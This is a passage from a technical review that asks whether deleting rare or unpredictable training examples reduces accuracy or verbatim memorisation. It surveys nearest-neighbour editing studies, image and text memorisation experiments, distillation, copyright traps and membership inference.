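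Real models presumably fall between these extremes. Ye and colleagues show that accuracy on facts is below the limit set by capacity whenever the training facts contain more information than the model can hold, and that a skewed distribution, with a few very common facts and many rare ones, makes the shortfall worse. A common fact contributes to the loss every time it appears, so it influences training much more than a rare one. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares training a model with limited capacity to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. In its experiments, models memorised almost none of a set of biographies, even after long training, when the biographies made up less than a critical share of the training mixture. Above that share, the models memorised many more.

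The selection method in *Cram Less to Fit More* uses only the training loss to decide what to keep. It aims to limit the number of facts and to make their frequencies more equal by giving common facts a smaller share of the training text. According to the paper's lay summary, the method skips facts that take up space but can't be learned, and puts more emphasis on rarer facts that the model can learn.

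The skipped facts are probably mostly rare, because models have trouble learning facts they seldom see. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) found that a GPT-2 model with 209 million parameters was 15.3% accurate on facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times, compared with 79.9% on more frequent ones. But the method does not drop a fact just because it is rare, and it favours a rare fact that the model can learn.

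Selection by training loss differs importantly from perplexity pruning, because a high training loss on a fact the model has met several times means that the model has failed to learn it. A rule that drops whatever stays unlearned would delete the garbled log file from the earlier table of invented passages but keep the news report, which the model memorises. There is therefore no reason to expect selection by training loss to reduce verbatim repetition. It is meant to increase memorisation of facts, which a model can recall without repeating the sentences they came from.

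Ye and colleagues first tested the method on partly synthetic data with hard-to-predict facts, where it raised accuracy to the capacity limit. They then trained language models from scratch on a version of Wikipedia with annotated entities. A GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many entity facts with the selected data as with standard training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. According to the lay summary, general language ability did not suffer. Since the larger model did no better, storage space was probably not the only limit, and some of the gain may have come from showing the smaller model rare facts more often. Both models are small by current standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger ones.

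### Spare capacity and useful rarities

Whether deletion helps or harms accuracy depends partly on how much spare capacity the model has. Experiments with synthetic facts suggest that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 1.75 gigabytes. Pretraining text runs to terabytes, and although much of it is predictable, the rest is probably still far too much to store. Fine-tuning the same model on one clinic's letters is more likely to leave spare capacity. Feldman's argument then applies fully, and deleting the only letter about a condition will reduce accuracy if the condition comes up again.

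A model with too little capacity will fail on some rare examples, so its accuracy depends on which ones it forgets. How often a case appears in the training data is some guide to how much accuracy would be lost by forgetting it. In Feldman's example with 1,000 training examples, a subpopulation seen twice almost certainly has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, so forgetting it reduces accuracy nearly four times as much as forgetting the average singleton (a subpopulation seen once). Singletons are therefore a reasonable place to start if the model has to forget something.

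Some rare text is useless for prediction, however much capacity the model has. One person's phone number doesn't help to predict anyone else's, so deleting it barely reduces accuracy, and if capacity is limited, deleting it leaves room for more useful text. A learner that has only the training set can't distinguish such text from rare text that is useful, but a program that recognises phone numbers can.

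## What classifiers lose when their exceptions are removed

Feldman's theorem predicts that a classifier that fails to fit its rare training examples will be less accurate if similar cases appear later. Whether they do depends on the data, so the prediction needs testing on real training sets. Researchers usually delete the most exceptional examples, train a classifier on the rest, and compare it with one trained after deleting the same number of ordinary or random examples. Computational linguists at Tilburg University ran a version of this experiment twenty years before Feldman published the theorem.

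### Deleting from both ends on four language tasks

Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel (1999), in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, turned four problems into classification tasks:

- **Pronunciation.** Given a letter and the three letters on either side, choose its sound and stress from 159 labels (675,745 examples).
- **Part-of-speech tagging.** Given the possible categories of a word and its neighbours, choose the word's category from 169 labels (1,046,152 examples).
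- **Prepositional-phrase attachment.** Given four words, decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun. In "eats pizza with a fork" it belongs to the verb, and in "eats pizza with anchovies" to the noun (23,898 examples).
- **Noun-phrase chunking.** Decide whether a word is inside a simple noun phrase, outside one, or at the start of one that directly follows another (251,124 examples).

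The learner, IB1-IG, is a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1. If several examples are equally near, it takes the most common label among them. The distance between two examples is the sum of the weights of the features on which they differ. A feature has a large weight if knowing its value greatly reduces the uncertainty about the label.

They scored how exceptional each example is in two ways. Typicality compares an example with the whole data set:

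Typ(X) = (average similarity of X to examples with the same label) / (average similarity of X to all other examples)

Similarity here is 1 − √(m/n), where m of the n features differ. A typicality below 1 means that the example resembles other classes more than its own. "Accuses Motorola of turnabout", labelled as attaching to the verb, has a typicality of 0.01 because phrases with "of" usually attach to the noun. A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. If the example shares only the word "of" with half of the noun examples and one in a hundred of the verb examples, and nothing with the rest, each match has a similarity of 1 − √(3/4), or 0.134. The average similarity is then 0.00134 for its own class and 0.067 for the other, and dividing the first by the second gives a typicality of 0.02.

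Class prediction strength looks only at the example's neighbourhood:

CPS(X) = (times X is the nearest neighbour of an example with the same label) / (times X is the nearest neighbour of any example)

An example that is nearest to eight others, and shares its label with two of them, scores 0.25. This score resembles IB3's track record without the confidence intervals. Neither score is exactly Wilson's test, which checks whether an example's neighbours predict its label. When less than 10% of examples are removed, the two scores select mostly different ones, except in tagging and attachment, where the selections overlap by up to 70%.

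For each score, Daelemans and colleagues removed between 1% and 50% of the training examples, starting with either the most exceptional or the most regular. They then checked whether IB1-IG did significantly worse on an untouched test set than it did with the full memory. The table gives the largest share they could remove without a significant loss. "None" means that removing even 1% caused one.

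| Task | Low typicality | Low CPS | High typicality | High CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | none | none | none | none |
| Tagging | none | none | 10% | 5% |
| Attachment | 2% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Chunking | none | 30% | none | 10% |

No deletion improved accuracy on any task. In tagging and attachment, losing regular examples did less harm than losing exceptions, as the theorem would suggest. Chunking is a partial counterexample, since IB1-IG tolerated the removal of the 30% of examples that predicted their neighbours worst. Pronunciation is also an imperfect fit, because although removing examples by any criterion reduced accuracy from the start, only the removal of the least typical examples avoided a dramatic drop when large shares were deleted.

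These limits are rough, because the editing tests used a single split into training and test data, and the test sets differed greatly in size. A loss of 0.1 percentage points is about 68 cases in the pronunciation test set, enough for a significance test to detect, but only about two in the attachment test set, which is too few. Some deletions that seemed harmless in attachment may therefore have done a little harm, and some of the significant losses in pronunciation may have been small.

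The same paper has stronger evidence from experiments that repeated the split ten times. Raising k lets ordinary neighbours outvote an exception without deleting it. Going from k = 1 to k = 3 lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 75.2% in attachment, from 97.9% to 97.3% in tagging, and from 93.5% to 92.7% in pronunciation, but raised it slightly in chunking, from 98.1% to 98.2%. Daelemans and colleagues also tried C5.0, a program that builds decision trees and can prune branches that rest on few examples. In pronunciation, it was 92.5% accurate with its usual pruning and 93.3% accurate when it kept every branch. Pruning made no significant difference in attachment and helped very slightly in tagging, so ignoring exceptions doesn't always reduce accuracy.

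### Small families that look like noise

Daelemans and colleagues attribute the losses to the structure of language, which has a core of regular cases and many small groups of exceptions, such as loan words with foreign spellings. *Czech*, for example, is among the least typical entries in the pronunciation data. A deletion rule removes a group with only two or three training examples as if it were noise, but other members of the group appear in new text, where the deleted examples would have given the right answer.

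To measure how scattered the classes are, they counted how many of each example's nearest neighbours share its label before the first one that doesn't. In pronunciation, 35.8% of the examples had no such neighbour and 59.9% had five or fewer. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the learner's accuracy of over 93%, since copying the nearest neighbour's label would get all of those examples wrong. The count presumably merged identical strings of letters or used a different distance measure from the learner's. Pronunciation still seems clearly much more fragmented than attachment, where about half of the examples had more than 40 such neighbours.

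They also looked at which stored examples the learner used to classify new cases. Even examples with a typicality below 1, or a CPS below 0.5, supported more right answers than wrong ones. This is weaker evidence for keeping them than it sounds, because IB1-IG was right between 83% and 98% of the time, and after a deletion the next neighbour might have given the same answer. More usefully, they found that accuracy falls as the nearest stored example gets less similar to the new case. Deleting an example leaves the new cases closest to it with a less similar neighbour, which tends to lower accuracy even when the deleted example looks dispensable.

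Two results the paper cites from other researchers suggest that the effect isn't limited to nearest-neighbour learners. Bod's statistical parser, which analyses a sentence by combining fragments of sentences analysed earlier, fell from 96% to 92% accuracy without the fragments that occurred only once. Collins and Brooks estimated attachment from counts of word combinations, and their accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.6% when they dropped every combination seen fewer than five times. Both systems estimate probabilities from text, so they are somewhat closer to a language model than IB1-IG is.

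### The most memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on neural networks that classify images. They scored each training image by label memorisation, which is counterfactual memorisation with performance measured by the probability of a correct label. To estimate the scores, they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 on subsets of each of two smaller collections, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

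Networks like these usually fit nearly all their training labels, so this probability is close to 1 for networks trained with the image. The score is then roughly 1 minus the probability that networks trained without the image predict its label. Deleting the most memorised examples from such a classifier's training set therefore removes nearly the same examples as deleting the least predictable ones. The two sets can differ more for a language model, because it may never learn some unpredictable examples, such as a garbled log file.

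About 32% of the ImageNet images had a score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, from about 73%, while removing as many random images lowered it by about 2.6. The exceptions therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than the average image. One reason the difference was small is that, while some exceptions were unusual but recognisable pictures, others were mislabelled or impossible to make out, and removing those probably did little harm.

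Feldman and Zhang then searched for useful memorised training images, meaning those that raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images in CIFAR-100. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Networks trained on a random 70% of the data reached 72.3%, so removing these images lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as removing 30% at random. Nearly all the loss was on the 888 test images, where accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 45.4%.

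This result overstates what an ordinary filter would lose. Feldman and Zhang selected the training images by their effect on the same test images they used to measure the loss. No filter could use that information, and one that deletes exceptions will also delete many that don't improve accuracy. Some pairs of training and test images are also near-duplicates or come from one series of photographs, particularly the pairs with an influence above 40 percentage points, which make up less than a fifth of the total. In those cases, the network benefits from having almost seen the test image already, which is less valuable in practice than recognising a new member of a rare group.

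Feldman and Zhang found only 35 influential pairs in MNIST, and memorisation mattered much less there. The digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, so an example is rarely the only one of its kind.

To save computation, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found just 38 images with a memorisation score above 0.25, whereas retraining the whole network found 18,099. The network that produced the representations had already trained on the images that each subset was supposed to leave out. Scoring text with a reference model that has trained on that text has the same defect.

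### The most memorised sentences

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment on text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, as a classifier on SST-2, SNLI and Yahoo! Answers. The classifier had to label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative in SST-2, decide whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI, and identify the topic of a question and its answer in Yahoo! Answers. The training sets had 6,920 examples for SST-2 and 10,000 for each of the others.

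Instead of training thousands of models, they estimated how far the probability of an example's own label would fall if that example had slightly less weight in training:

M(z) = −∇P(y|x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is an example with text x and label y, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of its loss, which determines the direction in which training on z moves the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the gradient into an estimated change in the parameters. ∇P(y|x) then converts that change into a change in the probability of the label. The estimate requires only one trained model, but it is an approximation for small changes in the example's weight. Zheng and Jiang also updated only the last two of DistilBERT's six layers and the output layer.

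The examples with the highest memorisation scores looked like exceptions. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative review sentence were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth. Many of these sentences praise one aspect of a film before condemning the whole. In one high-scoring SNLI example, the model had to infer that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano, but that pair of words occurred only twice in the training data.

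On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. On SST-2, removing the most memorised 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for random removal, a difference of about 13 sentences in a test set of 1,821. These figures are averages over five training runs, so the agreement between the tasks is more convincing than the size of any one gap. The small loss also shows how well a pretrained model performs with less data. DistilBERT had already learned a great deal of English before it was trained on the reviews, whereas the ImageNet networks learned only from the training images.

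### Running the old rules before fine-tuning

Researchers who want to shorten training have applied the nearest-neighbour deletion rules to text classifiers. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A comprehensive exploitation of instance selection methods for automatic text classification*, summarise the largest comparison, which covers 13 rules, including Hart's condensing, Wilson's editing and IB3. The researchers applied each rule to the documents' word frequencies, then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and similar pretrained models on the documents it kept. They measured macro-averaged F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight, however rare.

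Each rule removed between 15.6% and 91.1% of the documents on average. The rules rarely improved the classifiers, although several are meant to remove noise. Hart's condensing offered the best overall balance between the score, the amount removed and the time saved, though it did less well on the largest collections. It removed 46.6% of the documents on average and was one of three rules that kept the score intact on 12 of the 19 datasets. Another was LSSm, a newer editing rule, which preserved the score best and removed the fewest documents, 15.6% on average. IB3 came fourth for preserving the score.

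Wilson's editing was among the remaining seven rules that Cunha and colleagues judged ineffective. The seven did significantly worse than full training in 116 of 133 cases. That total doesn't show how often Wilson's rule failed, and some of the seven removed far more text than others. A rule that discards nine documents in ten may fail because too few remain, whichever ones it picks. Comparing each rule with random deletion of the same number of documents, a control Feldman and Zhang used, would have separated the effect of how many documents were removed from the effect of which ones.

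Cunha and colleagues later developed two rules. E2SC deletes redundant documents. It uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to estimate confidence in each document's known label, then selects documents to delete at random, with high-confidence documents more likely to be selected. It decides how many to delete by checking when the nearest-neighbour classifier begins to perform worse. An improved version removed 29% of the training documents on average without a significant loss on any dataset.

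The later rule, biO-IS, uses a simple statistical classifier called logistic regression and adds a step to remove noise. When the classifier gets a document's label wrong, biO-IS is more likely to delete the document if the wrong prediction was confident. For example, it is more likely to delete a sports article that the classifier labels as politics with 95% probability than one the classifier mislabels while giving three topics similar probabilities. The rule removed 40.1% of the documents on average, with no significant loss in the score on any of 22 datasets. In a test with deliberately inserted noise, biO-IS removed up to 66.6% of the noise, and none of the rules compared with it removed the noise satisfactorily.

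This is the best result here for a method that deletes any unpredictable examples. But most of what biO-IS removes may well be redundant, since E2SC alone removed 29%, and the summary doesn't report how much accuracy depended on the step for noise. The test for inserted noise measures how many wrong labels the rule catches, but not how many true exceptions it removes with them. The rule could remove a correctly labelled terrier, for example, because a classifier that knows only weights would make a confident wrong prediction about it.

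Cunha and colleagues could also easily miss small losses, because they compared averages over five or ten splits and corrected for making many comparisons. In the Tilburg experiments, Daelemans and colleagues could detect losses of a fraction of a point because some of their test sets had tens of thousands of cases. A finding of no significant loss is therefore weaker evidence that accuracy was preserved for biO-IS than it would have been for pronunciation.

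Silva, Meireles and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Efficiency*, fine-tuned BERT on news articles after E2SC or biO-IS had removed some of them, then examined which articles the model represented as close together. Both rules made neighbouring articles more similar, but only biO-IS consistently placed more of them in regions dominated by one class. Wilson's editing has a similar effect on a set of stored examples. The experiment used one dataset and didn't test whether the model did worse on unusual articles.

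### How many of the deleted examples are wrong

The results conflict less than they seem to, because data sets differ in their balance of wrong labels and true exceptions. Suppose that 20% of the labels in a two-class data set are wrong, and that an example's neighbours predict its true label 95% of the time. Wilson's test then deletes the 19% of examples that are mislabelled and whose neighbours predict the true label, along with the 4% that are correctly labelled but whose neighbours predict the wrong one. About five in six deletions remove an error, so editing will probably help.

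Most of the examples that editing would delete from the attachment data are probably labelled correctly, even though Daelemans and colleagues describe the data as noisy. Experienced annotators who saw the full sentences agreed with the recorded label 93.2% of the time, so perhaps 7% of the labels are wrong. Editing deletes the examples whose recorded label differs from the nearest neighbour's prediction, which is about 16.5% of them. Even if every disagreement with the annotators were a labelling error and editing caught them all, only about four in ten deletions would remove a wrong label. On cleaner data, the share of correct examples among the deletions would be higher.

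Researchers also disagree about what counts as noise. Cunha and colleagues count correctly labelled documents as noise if they differ so much from the rest of their class that they are useless or harmful for learning. Daelemans and colleagues think such examples are often useful, and that no score they tried could reliably separate them from errors. On Feldman's theory, their value depends on whether similar cases will recur. A high score on a test set of mostly ordinary documents therefore can't settle the dispute.

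These experiments measure how accurately systems choose a label or an analysis for each case, and none measures whether a model repeats its training text. How much removing exceptions affects a language model's accuracy may depend on the number of possible answers. Removing any exceptional examples reduced accuracy in pronunciation and tagging, which have 159 and 169 labels, but some could be removed without reducing accuracy in attachment and chunking, which have two and three. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which suggests that the effect would be closer to that in pronunciation, but four tasks with test sets of very different sizes are weak evidence for this.

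## Which text language models repeat word for word

The proposal to prune unpredictable text assumes that models store this text and later repeat it. Studies of language models only partly support this assumption. Models most readily recite text that is heavily duplicated or has a simple, repetitive form, and a filter that removes unpredictable text would keep most of it. Models can also memorise surprising text, but this usually takes many repetitions, and they often memorise it too weakly to recite it.

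### What 400 small models learned from each document

To estimate counterfactual memorisation, Zhang and colleagues took about two million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters each. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the documents, with 60 passes through them, so about 100 models saw any given document and about 300 did not.

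Documents of intermediate difficulty had the highest scores. Models predicted easy documents well without training on them, so training improved those predictions little. The hardest documents also scored low, because models still predicted them badly after 60 passes. Many of these had broken formatting or contained foreign languages.

The peak in the middle is partly a product of the scale. Zhang and colleagues measured how easy a document was by adding the accuracy of models trained on it to the accuracy of models that weren't, which gives a figure between 0 and 2. If accuracy on a document were 0% for models that hadn't trained on it and 100% for those that had, it would have the highest possible memorisation score and sit exactly in the middle, although nothing could be less predictable from the rest of the data. The peak therefore doesn't count against removing unpredictable examples,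 but the low memorisation scores of the hardest documents do, because a filter would delete those documents first and prevent almost no memorisation.

In the news collection, a report written in capital letters had a memorisation score of 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. An article about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, and two nearly identical notices about new stock options scored 0.04. Removing the highest-scoring documents might reduce accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on one document improved predictions of documents outside the training set, and the largest improvements were much smaller for documents with memorisation scores above 0.4. They suspect that many of these documents are low-quality text that doesn't help a model predict other text, though the validation set may have been too small to contain related documents.

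A high score doesn't mean that a model can repeat the document word for word. Even after 60 passes over their training documents, the news models' top guess was right for only 48% of the tokens in them, which is usually far too low for an exact 50-token match.

### Copies push the two measures apart

About 38,000 of the two million news documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the counterfactual score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Leaving out one copy makes little difference to a model that trains on the others. If a document had ten near-duplicates, a model trained without the document still had a 94% chance of training on at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that earlier studies found word-for-word generation rises with the number of copies, which is why deduplication reduces it.

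*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) traced text that a model generated with high confidence back to its training data. The sequences with the most matches were typically legal disclaimers, licence terms and HTML tags. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) tries to separate memorised text from text that is merely easy to predict. It divides the probability of a continuation after its true beginning by the probability of that continuation in general. Natural-sounding English tended to get low ratios. Company terms and conditions that appear word for word on several websites got high ratios, which suggests that they are memorised. Passages with web addresses, heavy formatting or niche topics also got high ratios, and a perplexity filter would probably delete some of these passages.

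### What models recite when nothing is copied

Duplication can't explain all memorisation, because models also memorise passages that occur only once in their training data. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied such passages in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, while testing distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". They fine-tuned the teacher on a million 256-token passages from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages that they say contains no duplicate sequences. They then trained two copies of a small model on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and one as the teacher's student. They ran the usual 50-token test on all the models.

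| Model family | Memorised by teacher | Memorised by ordinary small model | Memorised by student | Held-out perplexity, ordinary small model | Held-out perplexity, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 17.69 | 17.31 |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 34.61 | 28.15 |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 33.23 | 25.65 |

The students repeated less training text than the ordinary small models and predicted new text better, although nobody had removed any text. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the training target. Ordinary training keeps raising the probability of the token that follows, as if it were the only right answer. A student instead learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. When it lacks the capacity to match the high probabilities the teacher assigns in a difficult passage, it can spread probability over more tokens.

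The Pythia student memorised 706 passages, 676 of which the teacher and the ordinary small model had both memorised. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary model hadn't, but the student memorised only 18 of them. In a variant of the method, the student trained on text that the teacher had written. This student also memorised 0.07% of the passages and reached 56.7% accuracy on LAMBADA, against the ordinary model's 51.9%, but it memorised 50 of the passages the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model hadn't, instead of 18.

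Three runs of the ordinary Pythia model, with different starting values and data orders, memorised a common core of passages. The teacher memorised about 80% of the passages that the ordinary model did. These passages had much lower perplexity than a random sample of the others and compressed into fewer bytes with zlib, a standard compression program.

The low perplexity is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was measured with a model that had already trained on the passages. Compressibility, which zlib measures without using the model, was by far the best predictor of what the Pythia student would memorise. But zlib detects only repetition within a passage, such as a list whose lines all begin the same way, and misses similarity to other documents. FineWeb may also contain passages that share a template and differ by a few words, and some of the text could have been in Pythia's original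 training data. The safest conclusion is that when passages have no exact copies in the training data, models mostly recite those with a simple, repetitive form. A perplexity filter would tend to keep such text, because a model can predict each repetition from the one before.

*Beyond Frequency* (2025) classes about 79% of memorised samples as low in redundancy. That share doesn't show that low-redundancy text is more likely to be memorised, because most ordinary text may also count as low in redundancy.

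Borkar and colleagues also report that the three model families memorised entirely different passages, although all three tended to memorise text that compresses well. Each family assigned high perplexity to the passages that the others had memorised. If this is right, a reference model from one family would poorly predict what another will repeat. But a complete lack of overlap is suspicious. OLMo-2's teacher memorised 8.9% of the passages and Qwen-3's memorised 3.45%, so by chance alone they should have shared about 3,000 of a million. One possible cause is that each family splits text into tokens differently, so the 50-token prompts and continuations may not have covered the same words.

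Because the memorised passages are distinctive, a simple classifier could pick them out before distillation. Using only zlib compression and the teacher's perplexity, it found every memorised passage in the test data, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorised. The test data had only three other passages for each memorised one. At the same error rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,000 passages in the full million, or about 0.2%. Borkar and colleagues later built a similar classifier for ordinary fine-tuning.

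In a removal test, researchers deleted the 706 passages that the Pythia student had memorised and distilled a new student from the same teacher. The new student memorised only four passages, none of which the first student had memorised. However, the researchers chose what to delete by checking what a trained student had repeated, and that information isn't available before training. Most of the deleted passages were also at the predictable end of the scale, whereas the proposal would remove unpredictable ones.

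### Planted secrets and copyright traps

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* that sequences with more copies in the Pile tend to have lower perplexity, which means they are more predictable to a language model. A survey of memorised natural text could therefore make predictability look like a cause of memorisation when the real cause is copying. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting invented text in the training data, because they then control how predictable each text is and how often it appears.

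Meeus and colleagues planted "copyright traps" in 7,500 public-domain books. These are made-up sequences that an author could hide in a book to find out later whether a model had trained on it. The books became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The researchers then used membership inference to distinguish the planted traps from similar sequences they had left out. They reported the results as AUC, the chance that the attack gives a planted trap a higher score than an unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

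A 50-token trap with 100 copies in its book was almost undetectable, with an AUC of 0.52. A 100-token trap with 1,000 copies reached 0.75. Among traps of that longer, more repeated kind, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the least surprising to about 0.8 for the most surprising. This is good evidence that surprising text leaves a stronger trace than predictable text repeated equally often. But the experiment didn't test whether the model could reproduce the traps word for word.

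Other experiments show that models can recite planted text. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a model write realistic documents, such as articles and blog posts, about invented events. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Before training, the models could reproduce the exact last 50 tokens of almost none of the documents, and this stayed true for documents kept out of training. With repeated passes, the strongest models eventually memorised the endings of all the training documents. The exact wording was unpredictable from other text, so the proposal's premise holds here. However, Kirchenbauer and colleagues think the documents' familiar style made them faster to learn than random strings would have been.

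Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, varied the predictability of a secret more directly. They fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails formally and to end each one with a four-digit code. In some training runs the draft contained the code, and in others it had "[redacted]" in its place. Afterwards they hid the code, ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them, and computed

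exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one ranked 625th has an exposure of 4. For a model that has memorised none of the codes, the median exposure is about 1.

With codes hidden from the input, a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters reached a median exposure of 4 after eight appearances of each code. After 16, the median was at the maximum and the model could often reproduce the codes. Exposure stayed at the baseline for codes that were visible in the input during training. A larger test, in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify bank customers' queries, showed the same pattern. Median exposure reached the maximum within 16 appearances for hidden codes, but stayed below 1.2 after 64 for visible ones. When the researchers put a different code in the input, the model trained on visible codes copied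 the new one every time, because it had learned to copy from the input and did not have to store the codes.

So repetition produces memorisation only if the model has no easier way to predict the text, which supports the reasoning behind the proposal. The result doesn't fully apply to pretraining, because in this experiment only the model's reply counted towards the loss, so the model was never trained to predict the code in the draft. In pretraining every token counts, so if an email contains a phone number twice, the model can copy the second mention but still has to learn the first.

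Predictability and the number of copies don't fully determine what a model memorises. In the bank data, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some codes appeared more often. Perhaps the model learned from the frequent codes to recall codes in general. If so, deleting one set of secrets might protect others too. The effect of timing depended on the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). Codes that appeared late in training were the most exposed when the rate was constant, but the least exposed when it fell over time.

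### Detecting a text is easier than reciting it

Much of the evidence that models memorise surprising text comes from membership inference, which tests whether a model trained on a given text. Success at this is weak evidence that the model can repeat the text word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that extracting a text proves that the model trained on it, but that training on a text doesn't mean it can be extracted.

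*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) shows that identifying a training text can be much easier than extracting it. The paper tested an attack on a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass over about seven million web documents, using 128 other models for comparison. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. None of them was extractable in practice. Even for the easiest, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the right 50-token continuation once. Small models recite little after a single pass, so the difference may be smaller for larger models. Conversely, *Leak It* (2026) found that a model can recite a few documents word for word even when an attack looks useless on average across the whole collection.

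Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested both membership inference and recitation on the same planted texts. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on emails from Enron mixed with thousands of invented ones, which a model had written at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. Membership inference worked best on emails written at high temperatures, up to 3, where the text looks like random tokens. The recitation test, which gave the model 50 tokens and asked for the next ten, worked best on emails written at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5, which were unusual but mostly coherent. Truly random tokens were harder to detect than the high-temperature emails unless each text appeared 30 times.

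*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can memorise very surprising text that ordinary requests don't bring out. The researchers planted sequences in film reviews and news articles, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on these texts and had it write new ones. An attacker with access to the model detected planted sequences more easily the more surprising they were, right up to random tokens. An attacker who saw only the new reviews and articles did worse as the sequences became very surprising, and eventually no better than chance. Sequences with a normal beginning and a surprising end were often easier to detect from the new text than fully surprising ones with the same overall perplexity.

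Private information often appears as an unpredictable detail after an ordinary beginning, such as a phone number after "You can reach Dana at". The beginning is easy to use as a prompt, and the sentence's average perplexity may be unremarkable.

Model size also affects how surprising the memorised text is. Mitchell and colleagues varied the number of parameters that fine-tuning could change, and found that the text the model memorised best was more random when that number was higher. The proposal's premise may therefore fit models with plenty of spare capacity better than small ones.

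### Four texts and four ways of removing them

The table applies this evidence to four invented cases. The removal columns follow from each procedure's rules, not from an experiment. When applied to text, editing deletes a passage if the passages most similar to it predict different words at the point that matters, such as the digits of a phone number. Condensing keeps a passage only if the passages already kept don't predict it.

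| Text | Do models tend to repeat it? | Editing | Condensing | Deduplication | High-perplexity pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence with thousands of copies | Yes | Keeps every copy | Keeps one copy | Keeps one copy | Keeps every copy |
| Templated notice with changing names and dates | The fixed wording, yes; the details, seldom | Keeps most if it judges the fixed wording | Keeps a few | Keeps all if it needs exact matches; removes most if it accepts near matches | Keeps most |
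| Phone number seen once | Seldom, unless training repeats the passage many times | Deletes it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Usually keeps it |
| Phone number with twenty copies | Often after fine-tuning; less certain after pretraining | Keeps every copy | Keeps one copy | Keeps one copy if the surrounding text matches too | Usually keeps every copy |

Phone numbers are hard to predict, but a perplexity filter would miss one in an email unless it scored short stretches of text separately or the number stood almost alone. This is because perplexity is an average over the whole passage. Suppose an email has 100 tokens, three of which make up a nine-digit number, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the other 97 tokens have a perplexity of 15, the number raises the email's perplexity only to 17. If the model reads digits one at a time, each has a probability of about 1 in 10, which makes it easier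 to predict than the average token in the rest of the email.

Deduplication may also miss a phone number that appears on twenty different web pages, because the text around it differs on each page. Filters that look for exact copies can miss near-copies too. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes copyright traps that differ slightly from one copy to the next so that they get past such filters. It suggests that filters strict enough to remove the traps would probably make the model worse.

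Editing removes the phone number that models seldom repeat and keeps the one they repeat more often. As with the clinic's records, deduplicating first would fix this where it finds the copies. Deduplication would also leave only one copy of the licence, which editing might then delete if no other licence in the collection used similar wording.

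## Pretraining experiments with deduplication and perplexity pruning

Deduplication is the best-tested way to reduce verbatim memorisation by changing the training text. It removes very predictable text, whereas the proposal would remove unpredictable text. The closest large-scale test of the proposal is perplexity pruning that keeps only the low-perplexity part of a dataset.

### Finding copies in a large collection

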